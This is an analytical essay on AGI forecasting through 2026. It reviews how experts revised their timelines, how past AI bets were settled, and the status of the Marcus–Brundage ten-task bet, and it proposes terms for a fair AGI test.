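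In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that many experts pushed their dates for AGI back during 2025 and brought them forward again within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he compared them to a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin saw no progress in between on the abilities that critics had called essential, such as continual learning. As far as he can tell, more training had made each step reliable enough for agents to finish useful projects.

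Forecasters made some of their revisions because they had changed their formal models. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, added shortages of power, chips and data centres to its model. According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, this moved its central dates back about four years, to May 2031 for almost fully automated programming and July 2034 for superintelligence.

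Demis Hassabis has moved his AGI forecast earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 that autumn. He acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his public statements may not be pure forecasts.

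Shane Legg's forecast is easier to score because he gives probabilities. He distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In September 2026, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* reported that he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived. In November he raised the figure to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, after a run of scientific results that included the Riemann proof.

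A standard way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, where lower is better:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so Legg's earlier forecast could never have turned out badly wrong. At 65%, he will score 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't, though somebody will still have to decide whether it has arrived.

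Pixel Magazine reports that François Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward after GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, but it gives no year, so the revision can't be scored in the same way.

Vague definitions don't fully explain these differences. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that people with similar training and the same data often disagree about dates even when they use the same definition. They also point out that few forecasts in the field have been resolved, so we can't yet tell whose judgement to trust.

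### Predictions that have come due

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Nautilus*. He argued that scaling might already be near its limits and that AI would need to combine neural networks with explicit symbols. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and OpenAI's record of falling prediction error now runs through 2026, so Marcus was wrong if he meant that scaling would soon stop working. He was closer to right about symbols, since the most successful systems now use code and proof checkers. The essay gave no date for the wall and no way to measure it, so people still argue about whether he was right.

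In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, published in June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029. Musk did not take the bet.

The same month, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that image generators would soon learn to put the right things in the right places. They agreed on five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. For Alexander to win, a model had to produce a correct picture for at least three of the prompts by June 2025, with ten tries at each. He declared victory after three months, but readers disputed the pictures and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 ChatGPT's image generator produced correct pictures for all five. The bet took two attempts to settle even with such exact terms, and the result went against the view that scaling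 would leave this weakness in place.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu also bet on slower progress. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered even odds in 2022 that at most one of a list of milestones would be reached by the start of 2026. By February 2025, traders in the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chance of winning at 8%. They appear to have lost, because models passed 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems and then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They would probably have won a bet against only the milestone of a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed, which was also on their list.

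Forecasts of particular achievements have often been too cautious. The forecaster richardren gave a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, agents would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's measurements passed that level in February 2026, about 13 months before that date. A week before Anthropic announced its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was still 2035. thezvi notes, though, that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date. Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" about a month earlier. But Matt Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt on an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that a proof would appear by the end of 2026.

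But people who expected AGI itself to arrive quickly have not done well either. Musk predicted it for 2025 and, when that date passed, for 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In November 2026 he announced that superintelligence had arrived, so his second forecast came true by his own account, though LeCun and many others would disagree.

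Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more careful in 2023. In a transcript quoted in *The case for AGI by 2030*, he said that a model which seemed like "a generally well educated human" after an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". The forecast was reasonable, and today's best models may well meet it, but because he said "could", he would have been right even if they didn't. Mustafa Suleyman took more of a risk in February 2026 by predicting human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, that is, by August 2027. In mid-2026, the best agent matched paid professionals on only about 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

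### The ten tasks of the Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, announced the most careful attempt to bet on AGI in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

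At those stakes, Brundage needs to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever won, so money was not the main point.

Agreed judges will decide the result. They may allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The bet has a year left, so the verdicts below are provisional.

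| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Models can process video, but a fair test needs films newer than their training data | Open |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Models can read a whole novel at once | Probably met |
| Write newspaper-quality biographies and obituaries without inventions | Models still invent facts, though less often | Open |
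| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's small games | Probably met, if small games count |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | A legal-software company praises Astra's work | Open |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents write much longer programs, but not demonstrably bug-free ones | Open |
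| Write Pulitzer-level books | Critics still find models' prose poor | Not met |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | As for books | Not met |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help | The Riemann proof, with a mathematician choosing the approach | Disputed |
| Turn published proofs into code that a computer can check | Models have formalised very long proofs, mostly their own | Probably met |

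The evidence on invented facts comes from a test called AA-Omniscience. Pixel Magazine reports that the hallucination rate on this test fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate covers only questions the model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, so 51% does not mean that half of Astra's answers are wrong. The praise for Astra's legal work is weaker evidence, because Live Science took it from OpenAI's own announcement.

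In *AI #196*, thezvi concluded in November 2026 that models "remain remarkably bad at" creative writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted there, keeps trying to get good prose out of them and finds it very hard, but Dan Hendrycks thinks Gemini 4 Neon is great at writing. *Hurtling through 2026* uses a much lower standard and rates as probably true an earlier prediction that AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a visual novel as good as the trashiest ones people buy.

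If AI still can't write the books and screenplays, Brundage has to win all eight of the other tasks. If we treat the three that are probably met as certain and give him an independent 80% chance on each of the remaining five, he would win the bet about a third of the time. At 90% each, he would win 59% of the time.

A win for Marcus might be weak evidence about AGI, however. He and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring an expert, and four as testing the limits of the most proficient people. If a machine could do everything expected of ordinary adults and experts, it would complete six tasks, and Marcus would still win. When the bet was published, one reader similarly objected that few people can write a Pulitzer-level book. A win for Brundage would be more informative, because both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong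 evidence of generality.

### Terms both sides could accept

People could settle the bets on pictures and on a proof because they had agreed what to look for. Nobody can observe AGI directly, so a question about it needs a stand-in, such as assembling a model car or completing a list of ten tasks. Anyone who dislikes the result can then object that the stand-in doesn't measure AGI. This supports the mild form of the first criticism, that there is no agreed test. It doesn't support the strong form, that no test could succeed, because people can agree on a stand-in and on what it would show.

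In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg proposes a test that starts with a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. If a system passes them all, teams of people would spend months looking for weaknesses, with full access to the system. If they found none, it would count as minimal AGI. The search is a good idea because it stops developers from preparing only for a published list of tasks. But a determined team could find weaknesses in any person within months, so the teams should also run the search on human volunteers, and the machine should only have to do as well as they do.

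Before anyone ran the test, supporters and critics would also need to write down what they would conclude from each result. A critic who thinks no score could count should say so then, and supporters should say which failures would lower their confidence.

The tasks should include work the two sides disagree about. One might be a month-long project whose goal changes halfway through. Another might require the system to learn a skill in the first week and use it in the fourth, without retraining by the developer. An independent group should write new tasks after the model's training has ended, because leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, according to RAND's review. Ordinary adults should attempt the same tasks with the same tools, as in Google DeepMind's framework, and so should professionals. Physical tasks need a separate result, because Marcus and Brundage left them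 out, as do many definitions of AGI.

The agreement also has to specify the harness, the budget, the judges, the deadline and the number of attempts. For the proof task, Marcus and Brundage's clarified terms require 20 successes out of 20. A system that succeeds on only 86% of attempts would still pass that test about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate below 99% with 95% confidence, the judges would need about 300 successes in a row.
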